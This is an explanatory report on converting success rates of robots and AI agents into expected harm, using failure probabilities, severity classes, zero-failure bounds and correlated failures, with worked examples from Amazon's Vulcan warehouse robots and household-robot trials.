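# From Success Rates to Deployment Risk for Robots, Automated Vehicles and AI Agents

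## How a success rate becomes an expected amount of harm

Developers of robots, automated vehicles and AI agents usually report a system's performance as a success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. An attempt is one try at a defined unit of work, such as a grasp, a step, a detection or a call to a software tool. People deciding whether to deploy the system need to know how much injury and damage to expect from a year of use. Risk analysts convert the success rate into this estimate through a series of multiplications. Most of the difficulty lies in finding defensible values for the factors and remembering what the calculation leaves out.

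A machine that succeeds in 99% of attempts and makes 1,000 attempts a day fails about ten times a day. The count varies, mostly between four and sixteen. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of a day with no failures is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, which is roughly one day in 63 years. Whether ten failures a day matter depends on what happens in each one. Ten missed grips hardly matter if a robot arm can simply try again, but an arm that drops ten pans of hot oil a day is too dangerous to run.

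High success rates are also hard to compare by eye. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, estimates from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking is over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. At 1,000 attempts a day, a 99% success rate means ten failures and a 99.9% rate means one, and that tenfold difference carries through every later step of the calculation.

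### From failures to harm

The failure probability is therefore easier to work with. It is the chance that one attempt does not meet its success criterion under stated conditions, and for the example machine it is 0.01. The machine's exposure, the amount of use over which failures can accumulate, is 365,000 attempts a year, so the machine fails about 3,650 times a year.

Most of those failures do nothing. A hazardous failure is one that can injure someone or damage something unless something catches it. Suppose one failure in 1,000 is hazardous, which leaves 3.65 a year, and suppose safeguards catch half of those. About 1.8 harmful events a year remain. The last factor is severity, the size of the harm when nothing catches the failure. Since a cracked jar and a broken wrist have little in common, analysts sort harmful events into severity classes and add up the classes:

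**Expected harm per year = N × p × Σₖ (hₖ × uₖ × sₖ)**

- N is the number of attempts in a year.
- p is the failure probability in deployment.
- hₖ is the share of failures that are hazardous and belong to severity class k.
- uₖ is the share of those that nothing catches.
- sₖ is the average severity of an uncaught failure in class k, in a common unit such as money or days of lost work.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, prove a shorter version for a single decision, in which the expected loss is the probability of failure, times the probability of harm given failure, times the average severity of the harm. The loss is zero when no harm occurs, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If only failures cause harm, the probability of harm is the probability of failure times the probability that a failure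 leads to harm.

Srivastava and Sah then equate that middle factor with the chance that a failed output is executed, assuming that execution always causes harm. This assumption suits a trading program that sends a wrong order, but it fits a robot poorly, because a robot physically carries out nearly all its failed grasps and nearly all of them are harmless. The middle factor is therefore split into h, which depends on the task and the surroundings, and u, which depends on the safeguards.

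The safeguards around industrial robots are mostly physical. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists fences, interlocked guards, light curtains and pressure-sensing mats in its technical manual. In most installations, when a worker enters the guarded space, the robot goes into a safe state, a condition in which it does no harm, such as a stopped arm. But a light curtain can't stop a dropped bottle from hitting the floor, so u needs its own value in each class. Other measures in the manual, such as padding, rounded edges and limits on force, lower s and leave u roughly unchanged.

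A good system rarely fails, so testers have to provoke failures to measure u. In *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether an AI system may go into service, Srivastava (2026) recommends running the same tests with the safeguard off and then on. In an invented example, 12 of 40 failures end in harm with the safeguard off and 1 of 80 with it on. Comparing these raw rates suggests that the safeguard cuts harm by a factor of 24. Srivastava instead divides the upper confidence limit of the rate with the safeguard on by the lower limit of the rate with it off, and gets 0.41. On this more cautious estimate, the 120 provoked failures support only the claim that the safeguard removes at least 59% of the harm.

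Severity can also vary a great deal while the probability of failure stays fixed. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) give the example of hot coffee, which is worse to spill than iced water even when both spills are equally likely. They simulated a robot arm carrying an object over a table along four paths, 60 times per path, with a 25% chance in each run that the arm would drop the object at a random moment. The average severity of a drop ranged from 0.27 on the best path to 5.6 on the worst, about twenty times higher, because of what lay beneath the path. These averages are rough, since each path had only around 15 drops. Their geometric model correctly predicted which paths were best and worst, but it predicted severities of 0.24 and 0.43 for them and so missed most of the difference.

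The example machine can now have a severity. The costs and shares below serve only as an illustration (measured classes for a real warehouse robot look different):

| Class | Share of harmful events | Events per year | Cost of one event | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 90% | 1.64 | $50 | $82 |
| Damaged equipment | 9% | 0.16 | $2,000 | $329 |
| Injury | 1% | 0.018 | $200,000 | $3,650 |
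| All | 100% | 1.83 | | about $4,060 |

Nine tenths of the expected cost comes from an event that happens about once in 55 years. In a typical year the owner pays for a jar or two. The $4,060 figure is therefore a poor guide to what the owner will pay in any actual year, though it is a fair basis for an insurance premium.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products are equal. They preferred to define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and to use the list to draw a curve showing how likely the damage is to exceed any given size. The table above is such a list, and its last column discards most of the information. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of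 Risk* uses expected damage per year as its working definition and includes the curve to show whether many small losses or a few large ones make up the total.

An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, and it is easily confused with the loss from a single outcome. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set $440 million equal to the probability of failure times 0.9 times a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the release had a 98% chance of failing. But $440 million is the loss from one release that failed, not the average loss over all releases. If such a release failed one time in 1,000, the expected loss per release would be $450,000, even though a failure would still cost the firm hundreds of millions.

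The sum leaves out two kinds of harm. The first is harm that occurs without a failure. Srivastava accounts separately for damage from behavior that meets every specification and for damage from misuse, and the failure probability plays no part in either. For example, a robot can have a perfect success rate while blocking a fire exit with a box, if its instructions say to put the box there. The second is harm of a kind that nobody listed, which the sum in effect gives a probability of zero. Kaplan and Garrick suggest a modest remedy, which is to add a class called "other" and estimate its probability from whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

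### The failure probability in use

The p in the formula is seldom the one on the benchmark. In use, a machine meets many conditions, each with its own failure probability, and the p that counts is their average, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

**p = Σ (share of attempts made under condition c × failure probability under condition c)**

Suppose that the example machine earned its 99% on rigid boxes. At work, 90% of the items are rigid boxes and 10% are soft bags, on which it fails one time in ten. Then p is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.019. Harmful events nearly double, to about 3.5 a year, and the bags account for more than half of all failures. (If dropped bags are also more dangerous than dropped boxes, h varies with the condition as well, and the analyst has to do the whole sum separately for each.)

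Software engineers call the set of weights an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution over inputs that represents how often each is expected in operation. Ordinary accuracy testing does not apply these weights. As *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out, test accuracy estimates reliability in use only if the test set already represents that use.

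The weights can affect the result more than any other part of the calculation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, GPT-4o would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, the same model would fail on about 41%.

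Robot policies, the trained programs that turn camera images into movements, show the same sensitivity:

- *EffectWAM* (2026) reports 74.2% success for a two-armed policy in simulated scenes with randomized conditions, after training on clean scenes only. Its average over both kinds of scene is 83.0%, which implies about 92% in the clean ones. The failure probability roughly triples, from 8% to 26%.
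- *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, has one policy falling from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions leave the range of its training.
- On real robots, *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports an average score of 59.6 under familiar conditions and 40.2 when several things change at once.

Running more trials under the same narrow conditions makes the success rate for those conditions more precise, but it does not close this gap. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked two widely used simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN. On LIBERO, they ran each of three policies 10,000 times with new starting positions from the benchmark's own generator, and success changed by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, where a policy has to complete five tasks in a row, the official test always places the blocks in the same positions. Jiang and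 colleagues moved the blocks to other positions within the training range, so in principle nothing was new to the policies. The share of complete five-task chains fell by 25.0, 13.5 and 6.4 percentage points for the three policies tested.

The lower success rates on the randomized scenes don't measure performance in deployment either. Those scenes aren't designed to match a particular kitchen or warehouse, and a warehouse whose owner controls the lighting and shelving may well be easier than the benchmark. Estimating p requires recording which conditions the machine encounters in deployment and how often.

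### Attempts, hours and miles

A failure probability belongs to an attempt. Safety targets and accident statistics mostly come per hour or per mile, and that quantity is a failure rate. To convert, multiply by the pace of work:

**failures per hour = attempts per hour × failure probability**

Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention. That is about 35 napkins and 0.2 failures an hour, or one failure roughly every five hours. A machine with the same success rate that made 1,000 attempts an hour would fail six times an hour. For a vehicle, dividing the hourly failure rate by the average speed gives the failure rate per mile, so one failure per 1,000 hours at 25 miles per hour is one per 25,000 miles.

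The choice of unit can make a system look safer than it is. If the napkin robot runs at half speed and its success rate holds, its failures per hour halve but its failures per napkin stay the same, so an owner with a fixed pile of napkins will see as many failures as before. Some failures, such as a dead battery or a worn joint, depend more on elapsed time than on the number of attempts, and need their own rate. The protection system of a nuclear plant rarely has to act, so engineers use its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when the plant needs it.

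When attempts are many, failures rare and each attempt independent of the others, the exact pace and probability stop mattering, and the expected number of failures, μ = N × p, is all that anyone needs. The chance of seeing exactly k failures is then close to the Poisson formula:

**P(k failures) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!**

For k = 0 this is e^(−μ). The example machine has μ = 10 for a day, so the formula gives e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045, and the exact probability is 0.000043. Over T hours at a constant rate λ, μ is λT, so the chance of a clean run is e^(−λT).

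The formula is more useful for the harmful events, which average 1.8 a year. It gives a 16% chance of a year with none and an 11% chance of a year with four or more. So if six owners use identical machines in the same way, one of them will probably have no harmful events in the first year, and another could easily have four or more.

### What a record without failures can establish

Often the only evidence about a serious failure is that it has not happened yet. The rule of three is the standard way to quantify this evidence. If n independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, n trials would produce no failure less than 5% of the time.

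*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule of three when a report gives a complication rate of zero, and states it for samples of more than 30 patients. Fifty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly 6%. Using the exact version of the calculation, Srivastava gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of failure-free trials needed to bound the failure probability below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001, so each tenfold reduction in the bound requires about ten times as many trials.

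Robot tests are usually far smaller. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 real-world manipulation tasks, gives each policy ten trials per task. A policy that passes all ten trials of a task could still fail it a quarter of the time.

Showing that harmful events are rare takes many attempts. The example machine causes harm in about 5 of every million attempts. To show by the rule of three that its rate is no higher than that, the owner would need 600,000 attempts without harm, or 600 days of work. A machine whose true rate is exactly 5 in a million would pass this test only 5% of the time, because it would cause an average of three harmful events in that many attempts. The test is therefore practical only for a machine much safer than the target.

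An analyst can instead bound each factor separately, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several such bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose none of 300 failures is hazardous, and in a separate test a safeguard catches all of 300 provoked hazards. Each result gives a 95% upper bound of 1%, and the product of the two bounds is 1 in 10,000. If the true product were that large, the chance of both tests coming out clean would be at most 0.25%, well below the 5% that a 95% bound implies. Overestimating risk is the safer error, but it makes comparisons unfair, because it overstates the risk of a system with many separately tested safeguards more than that of a system with a single test.

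The rule also requires the trials to be independent and run under the conditions of actual use. A thousand grasps in one afternoon, with one camera calibration and one box of objects, may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent trials.

### Failures that come together

Failures are correlated when they are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. For example, each robot in a fleet of 100 might have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The robots could fail independently, or they could all run the same software and depend on the same server, so that on any day either all of them fail or none does.

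| | Independent | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99% |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 1 | 10 |
| Worst day of a typical year | about 5 robots | 100 robots |

Both fleets average 365 failures a year. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are independent. The harm formula can therefore add up severity classes without assuming anything about how they are related. Srivastava writes that "dependence matters for everything beyond the mean".

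Real fleets lie between the two extremes, and even a small correlation can greatly increase the variance of the daily count. If every pair of robots has correlation ρ, the variance is the independent variance times 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is now the number of robots. With 100 robots and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is about 11, so the standard deviation more than triples. Correlation between trials reduces a test's effective sample size by the same factor, so 100 trials with a correlation of 0.1 estimate the failure probability about as precisely as nine independent trials.

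Two fleets can have the same number of failures but different amounts of harm. Suppose a crew can restart ten stopped robots a day. In the fleet whose robots fail independently, no robot ever waits. In the fleet whose robots fail together, each bad day leaves 90 robots standing overnight, then 80 the next night, and so on, for a total of 450 robot-days of waiting. This happens three or four times a year. Severity now depends on how many robots fail at once, but the formula uses a fixed average severity, so it gives the wrong answer unless the analyst enters the joint failure as a separate class. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and use separate models to estimate how often it will happen.

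Correlation between failures matters most for backups. Suppose one robot from the fleet has a spare, and each is down one day in 100. If they fail independently, both are down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If they always fail together, both are down on one day in 100, and the spare adds no protection. Srivastava gives a range for two safeguards, one that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 20%. Both fail 2% of the time if they are independent. If nobody has shown that they are, both could fail anywhere from 0 to 10% of the time, and 10% is the figure to plan with.

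Correlation also changes the expected harm itself here, because u is a share of hazardous failures, not of all the occasions on which a safeguard might act. Suppose the camera that guides the arm also feeds the system that detects people. A smear on the lens then makes a bad movement more likely and a timely stop less likely at once. The detection system may miss one person in a hundred on an ordinary day but most of them on a day when the arm is malfunctioning, and the formula should use the second rate.

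## What Amazon's stowing robot dropped and damaged in 100,000 attempts

The severity classes for the example machine were invented. Amazon has published real ones for one of its Vulcan robots, which puts goods on warehouse shelves. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports how 100,000 of the robot's attempts ended and separates the failures that waste a few seconds from the ones that break something.

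Stowing means putting newly arrived goods into storage. The goods go into tall fabric bookcases called pods, which mobile robots carry to workstations around the edge of the storage area. Each bin in a pod holds a tight mix of unrelated products, and elastic bands across the front keep them from falling out while the pod moves. One warehouse can stock more than a million different products, so the stowing robot has only rough estimates of an item's size and weight. It has to pull the bands aside, find or make a gap, and push the item in without pushing anything else out.

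First, a human worker called the inductor takes items out of their crates, checks them for damage, holds back anything the robot can't take, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One inductor supplies three robots. If a bin already has a large enough gap, the robot does a direct insert, feeding the item straight in from a gripper with small conveyor belts on its paddles. If not, it does a bin sweep, first sliding a thin aluminum plank into the bin to push the contents to one side.

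Item tracking labeled some outcomes automatically, and human observers checked those labels and assigned the rest. A success is an item stowed correctly with nothing dropped or damaged. In an unproductive attempt, the item doesn't go in, but the robot keeps hold of it and can send it back for another try. All other attempts are defects, mostly drops, which Amazon calls "amnesty." Drops include items knocked out of the bin as well as the item in the gripper.

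| Outcome | All attempts | Direct inserts and stacking | Bin sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 100,000 | 79,795 | 20,204 |
| Success | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |
| of which dropped item | 3.77% | | |
| of which other | 0.82% | | |
| of which damage | 0.24% | | |

The sample is large enough to estimate precisely how often even the rarest class, damage, occurs. The 244 damaging attempts give a 95% interval of about 0.21% to 0.27%, if the attempts were independent. The "other" category is looser and covers events that the observers thought someone should correct, such as an item hanging over the edge of its bin, which could fall once the pod starts moving.

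Bin sweeps make up a fifth of the attempts but two fifths of the defects, so the overall defect rate depends on how often the robot sweeps, and therefore on how full the pods are. If sweeps made up 40% of attempts, the overall rate would rise from 4.8% to 6.0% without any change in the robot.

### How items fall and break

Drops and unproductive attempts mostly start the same way, with too little room or an item that catches on something, and differ in whether the robot detects the problem. The robot measures the gap with the plank before inserting an item, and it monitors the gripper and its belts for signs that the item is stuck. These checks work badly on thin or soft items, which transmit little force. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the bin, bent downward and slid off the edge, while the robot continued as if the toy had gone in.

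Roughly a third of the failures got past the checks. Of the 14,141 attempts that didn't succeed, 4,830 ended in a defect and 9,311 were unproductive but ended with the item safely in the gripper. The share is an estimate because some of the unproductive attempts, such as those where the plank never got into the bin, may not have put anything at risk.

The elastic bands were the largest single cause of drops. The robot failed to clear them completely on 4.8% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 19% of all drops. A band can fling the item back out.

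Damage has more varied causes. Over a quarter of it comes from items hitting the floor, 14% from book pages folding back against a neighboring item on the way in, 10% from the gripper crushing light boxes, and 6% from the plank hitting items. The robot squeezes every item with 80 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8 kg object, so the obvious fix for the crushing is to grip light boxes more gently. Damage to books is harder to prevent, because even a very small overlap with a neighboring item can catch a page.

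Dropping an item usually didn't damage it. About 61 of the 3,767 drops, or roughly one in 60, caused damage that the observers could see. Those 61 were a quarter of the 244 damage cases.

### A day's work, and a year's

The robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour in March 2025, and Amazon wants them to be able to run for more than 20 hours a day. At that rate, one robot would stow 4,480 items in 20 hours, which would take about 5,220 attempts if the hourly figure counts only successful stows. Amazon's workers now stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand, and its design target is for robots to stow 80% of items, so the last column assumes 11.2 billion robot stows a year.

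| Outcome | One robot, per day | 80% of Amazon's stows, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unproductive attempt | 486 | 1.2 billion |
| Dropped item | 197 | 490 million |
| Other defect | 43 | 107 million |
| Damaged item | 13 | 32 million |

Reaching the totals in the yearly column would take about 6,850 robots working every day of the year. The totals also depend on every warehouse having the same rates, mix of goods and crowding in its pods as this one, and on the robot never improving. Amazon will probably improve it, because Hudson and colleagues write that damage has to stay at "very low levels" for the system to be commercially viable, and that scaling up will require a disproportionate effort on defects. The yearly column is more useful for showing why that effort is needed than as a forecast.

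Amazon puts more weight on defects than on unproductive attempts because a person has to sort out each defect. If finding, checking and returning a dropped item takes a worker two minutes (an assumption, as Amazon gives no figure), the 197 drops a day take 6.6 hours of human work. A person stowing at the human average of 243 items an hour would need 18.4 hours to do the robot's daily work, but the robot also needs a third of an inductor's time, or 6.7 hours. The robot therefore saves 11.8 hours of labor a day before counting the drops and 5.2 hours after. The 486 unproductive attempts take 2.6 hours of the robot's time but no human work.

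Drops and damage can be added together only if each has a price. The robot dropped about 15 items for each one it damaged, so damage is the larger total cost only if ruining an item costs more than about 15 times as much as picking one up.

None of the classes is an injury. The robots work in their own cells, and the direct harm is to the goods. But an item that comes loose later could put a person at risk. North Bay Business Journal's *Inside an Amazon warehouse, robots' ways rub off on humans* describes an "amnesty team" whose members put on special vests and walk into the caged area where the mobile robots run to retrieve fallen items. The stowing robots may also make the work safer, because they give priority to the top rows, which people can reach only with a step ladder. Any falls this prevents should count as a benefit, but Hudson and colleagues estimate only the effect on speed, a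 4.5% gain for the human stowers.

### The missing human figure

People also drop and damage items, so the harm the robot adds is the difference between its rate and theirs. Amazon doesn't seem to have published a human defect rate per stow, and *Stow* compares people and robots only on speed.

The nearest figures to a human damage rate measure other things. A project summary from the University of Michigan (2021) reports that picking and stowing together cause 47% of the inventory-record errors in Amazon's North American warehouses, but this doesn't measure how often a stow goes wrong. According to an article by Amazon, up to five employees check each product for damage on its way through a warehouse, and they rarely find any. This suggests a low human rate, but someone who checks products all day might also describe damage as rare at the robot's rate of about one item for every 350 stowed.

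The conclusion depends on how often people damage items, which is missing from the data. If people damage one item in 1,000, they would damage about 11 million in the 11.2 billion stows, and robots would damage about 21 million more than that. If people damage one in 350, robots would damage about the same number as people.

### A failure rate that the planner partly chooses

At any moment the robot may have 32 items waiting and 52 bins in front of it. A planning program picks the item, the bin and the movement. If it filled only the roomiest bins, the robot would rarely fail, but it would keep sending away pods with usable space, and each change of pod takes about six seconds. So Amazon accepts some risk of failure in return for speed.

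The version that stowed 224 items an hour follows simple rules. It ranks movements by how often each has succeeded, uses direct inserts first, and requires a fixed margin between the item and the gap. A wider margin would reduce failures but leave the pods emptier. While collecting training data, the system relaxes the margins or picks a movement at random up to 5% of the time, so that later models can learn from attempts the rules would have avoided.

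A newer version estimates the odds for each combination of item, bin and movement, and looks for the one with the highest expected stowing rate:

**expected rate = P(success) × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + P(failure) × N / (T + t₀)**

N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time that took, and t₁ and t₀ are the predicted durations of a successful and a failed attempt. When N is large, an attempt raises the average rate if its chance of success divided by its expected duration is higher than the current rate.

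Direct inserts average 11.3 seconds, including failures, or 290 items stowed an hour. Sweeps average 15.4 seconds and succeed two thirds of the time, or 156 items an hour. If a robot normally stows 224 items an hour, an average sweep puts it 0.29 items behind that pace, while changing the pod puts it 0.37 behind. Ignoring what the next pod looks like, sweeping is therefore the better choice for the planner, even though one sweep in ten ends in a defect. If the pods are crowded and the robot's running rate drops, sweeping becomes even more favorable, and the robot takes more risks.

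In a test on 922 pods, the newer planner stowed 326 items an hour and the older one 308. Hudson and colleagues report the speeds from that test but not the defects, which would have been useful because the formula ignores the severity of a failure and counts only the time it takes. A failed direct insert takes 18.2 seconds on average if the robot keeps hold of the item and 10.2 seconds if it ends in a defect, so measured by time alone, a drop is the better way to fail. Separate constraints rule out some bad choices, such as putting heavy items high up, but a planner meant to limit harm would also need a penalty for each kind of defect.

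The elastic bands are a clearer case of deliberately accepting a risk of failure. When the robot detects that a band still overlaps the opening, it tries to stow the item anyway, because 60% of these attempts succeed and trying takes only one to four more seconds. The published percentages, applied to all 4,800 attempts with badly opened bands, imply about 2,900 items stowed and 700 dropped, or one drop for every four successes. If the robot had aborted each time, its success rate would have fallen from 86% to 83%, but it would have been better to work next to, because its drops would have fallen from 3.8% to about 3.1%. Amazon is developing a model for determining when the robot should abort.

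### Why 86% and "over 99%" can both be right

Rivière and Denain name Vulcan as their example of a robot already doing this kind of work, and their interviewees put reliability in such deployments at over 99%. A failure probability of 14% is at least 14 times higher than that. Much of the gap may come from the definition of success, which Rivière and Denain don't give. The same 100,000 attempts support several different rates:

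| What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The item goes in at the first attempt, with no defect | 85.86% |
| The item goes in eventually, with no defect (if retries have the same odds) | 94.7% |
| The attempt causes no defect | 95.17% |
| The attempt damages nothing | 99.76% |

Only the last definition gives a rate above 99%. The interviewees may instead have meant how often a robot gets stuck and needs human help, which is how some of the industry measures performance. Fortune (2026) reports that Nomagic, another maker of warehouse robots, measured the benefit of a new AI model by the number of human interventions its robots needed, which fell by about half. The interviews may also have covered easier jobs, such as unloading cardboard boxes.

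Amazon's Robin arms have an easier job, lifting sealed packages off a conveyor by suction, but their first attempts still fail more than 1% of the time. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article on Amazon's warehouse robots, gives success rates of 92.28% for the best hand-written method of choosing packages and 93.73% for a learned one, with about 1.16 million picks for each. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) says the fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day. At the better success rate, that means up to about 400,000 failed picks a day. Amazon probably couldn't run the fleet if people had to deal with most of them.

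An analyst can't use the 1% figure from the interview as a failure probability in the harm formula without knowing what it counts. Combining a 1% failure probability with the stowing robot's mix of failures would understate the damage by a factor of 14. If the 1% already counts only damage, the same step would understate it by a factor of about 58, because only one in 58 of the robot's failures is damage and the calculation would exclude the other failures a second time.

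### Picking, and the figures since

Another Vulcan robot takes ordered items out of the bins. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports that the robot processed more than 12,000 customer orders in about six months from October 2024, with a success rate above 90%. The detailed results cover January to March 2025, when the robot received 6,561 requests, tried to extract 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9% of the attempts and 71.5% of the requests.

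Most of the difference comes from requests that the robot rejected. In 19% of cases, it opened the bands, inspected the bin and found no safe way to get the item out, so the software sent the job to a human station. The robot rejected more than 60% of requests before Amazon added a filter that uses photographs of the bins to remove many of the hard cases in advance. As with stowing, the success rate depends heavily on which jobs the system attempts. When the robot rejects a job, a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to another station, which may add to congestion on the floor.

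The picking robot's failures were also milder. In 308 cases, 6% of attempts, it failed to get the item out. It pulled out something else as well in 121 cases, took the wrong item in 16, dropped something outside the conveyor under the bin in 20, and damaged something in 7. It dropped items past the conveyor in 0.4% of attempts, about a tenth of the stowing robot's rate. Park and colleagues had added the conveyor after seeing items fall to the floor in early trials. The robot damaged something in 0.14% of attempts, but with only seven cases the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.28%, so picking may damage items at least as often as stowing does.

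Amazon has since expanded the program but does not seem to have published newer failure rates. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that a trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six robots to 30. If all 30 were stowing at the published rates for 20 hours a day, they would drop about 5,900 items a day and damage about 380. In October 2026, Huxiu still relied on the early-2025 results for Vulcan's success rate. By then Amazon had over a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that handle goods. It expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Amazon introduced another system, Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms, in October 2025, but it was out of use by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*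 (Greenawalt, 2025).

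## What laboratory trials of household robots say about a year of use

Amazon could count 244 damaged items because it had 100,000 attempts at one job in one building. Developers of household robots usually test many jobs, each a few dozen or a few hundred times, and they tend to publish how often the robot succeeded but not what happened when it failed. A robot doing housework for a year would make more attempts than nearly all of these trials contain, in a home where no developer has tested a robot.

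### Current success rates

Robots get their best results on laundry, but these depend heavily on the item. Rivière and Denain report that robots from Physical Intelligence, a developer of general-purpose robot models, succeed on 95% of t-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. They therefore fail five times as often on the harder items.

DYNA's napkin robot, which succeeded 99.4% of the time, had an easier job. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes a pair of robots that took a cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. Across 850 napkins, a 99.4% success rate means about five failures. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the total at more than 700, which would mean about four. On either count, the true failure probability probably lies between 0.2% and 1.5%, if the folds were independent. In a much larger sample from a commercial laundry,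 DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, so about 2,000 were rejected, or 22 a day.

A fold can also count as a success even if it is poorly done. According to DYNA's announcement in the Winchester Sun, its newer model, DYNA-2, met customers' quality standards 1.55 times as often as its predecessor, although both had a task success rate of 99.9%. At one customer's site, where neither model had site-specific training, 87% of the new model's work passed, compared with 46% of the old model's.

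Success rates are lower for chores that involve a whole room. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and only a finished task counted as a success. A Chinese account of the same test, *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026), reports 237 successes in 420 trials.

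Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) covers odder jobs that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as challenges, including washing a greasy pan, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. The company trained its model on each job separately, mostly with less than nine hours of data, and the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. The company gives no trial counts, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for that figure. The robots' average progress through a task was 72%, so they left many jobs partly done. A robot that stops while carrying a pan may cause harm, unlike one that stops while folding a shirt.

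### How much a few trials can establish

If a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials, the rule of three gives a rough upper bound of 15% on its failure probability, at 95% confidence. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A robot that failed at that rate and handled 300 objects a day would average about 42 failures daily.

Comparing two models takes more trials. The Toyota Research Institute used 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation to compare one broadly trained model, adapted to each task, with models trained for a single task. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. If two models each get 50 runs on a task and succeed about half the time, their success rates have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. At 100 runs per task, 1,800 runs are enough for 18 tasks. Samples of this size can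 rank models, but they are too small to measure how often rare hazards occur. A hazardous failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts would occur about twice in 1,800 runs.

The calculation for 20 trials also assumes that they are independent, and robot trials usually come in clusters. A tester sets up a scene, such as one kitchen with one set of dishes, and runs the robot there many times. If the light or the height of the counter confuses the robot once, it will probably do so again. The correction is the one that applies to fleets whose robots fail together:

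**equivalent independent trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number in each scene, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same scene. The correlation is 0 if the scene makes no difference and 1 if all trials in a scene end the same way. For 500 trials in ten scenes of 50, with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, and the 500 trials carry the information of about 46. The layout of the trials can matter more than their number:

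| 500 trials, correlation 0.2 | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on failure probability if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 500 scenes, 1 trial each | 500 | 0.6% |
| 50 scenes, 10 trials each | 179 | 1.7% |
| 10 scenes, 50 trials each | 46 | 6% |
| 1 scene, 500 trials | 5 | 45% |

Running more trials in the same scenes adds little information. With ten scenes and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same scene, even a million trials are equivalent to no more than 50 independent trials.

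Figure's test had a fairly good layout, with an average of 14 trials in each of 30 homes. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval around its 56% result would run from 52% to 61%. With a correlation of 0.2 within homes, the 420 trials provide about as much information as 117 independent trials, and the interval widens to 47% to 65%. DYNA's napkin run has the layout in the last row of the table. It shows the owner of that room that the robot can fold that kind of napkin there all day, but it is weak evidence about any other room.

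### New homes and new objects

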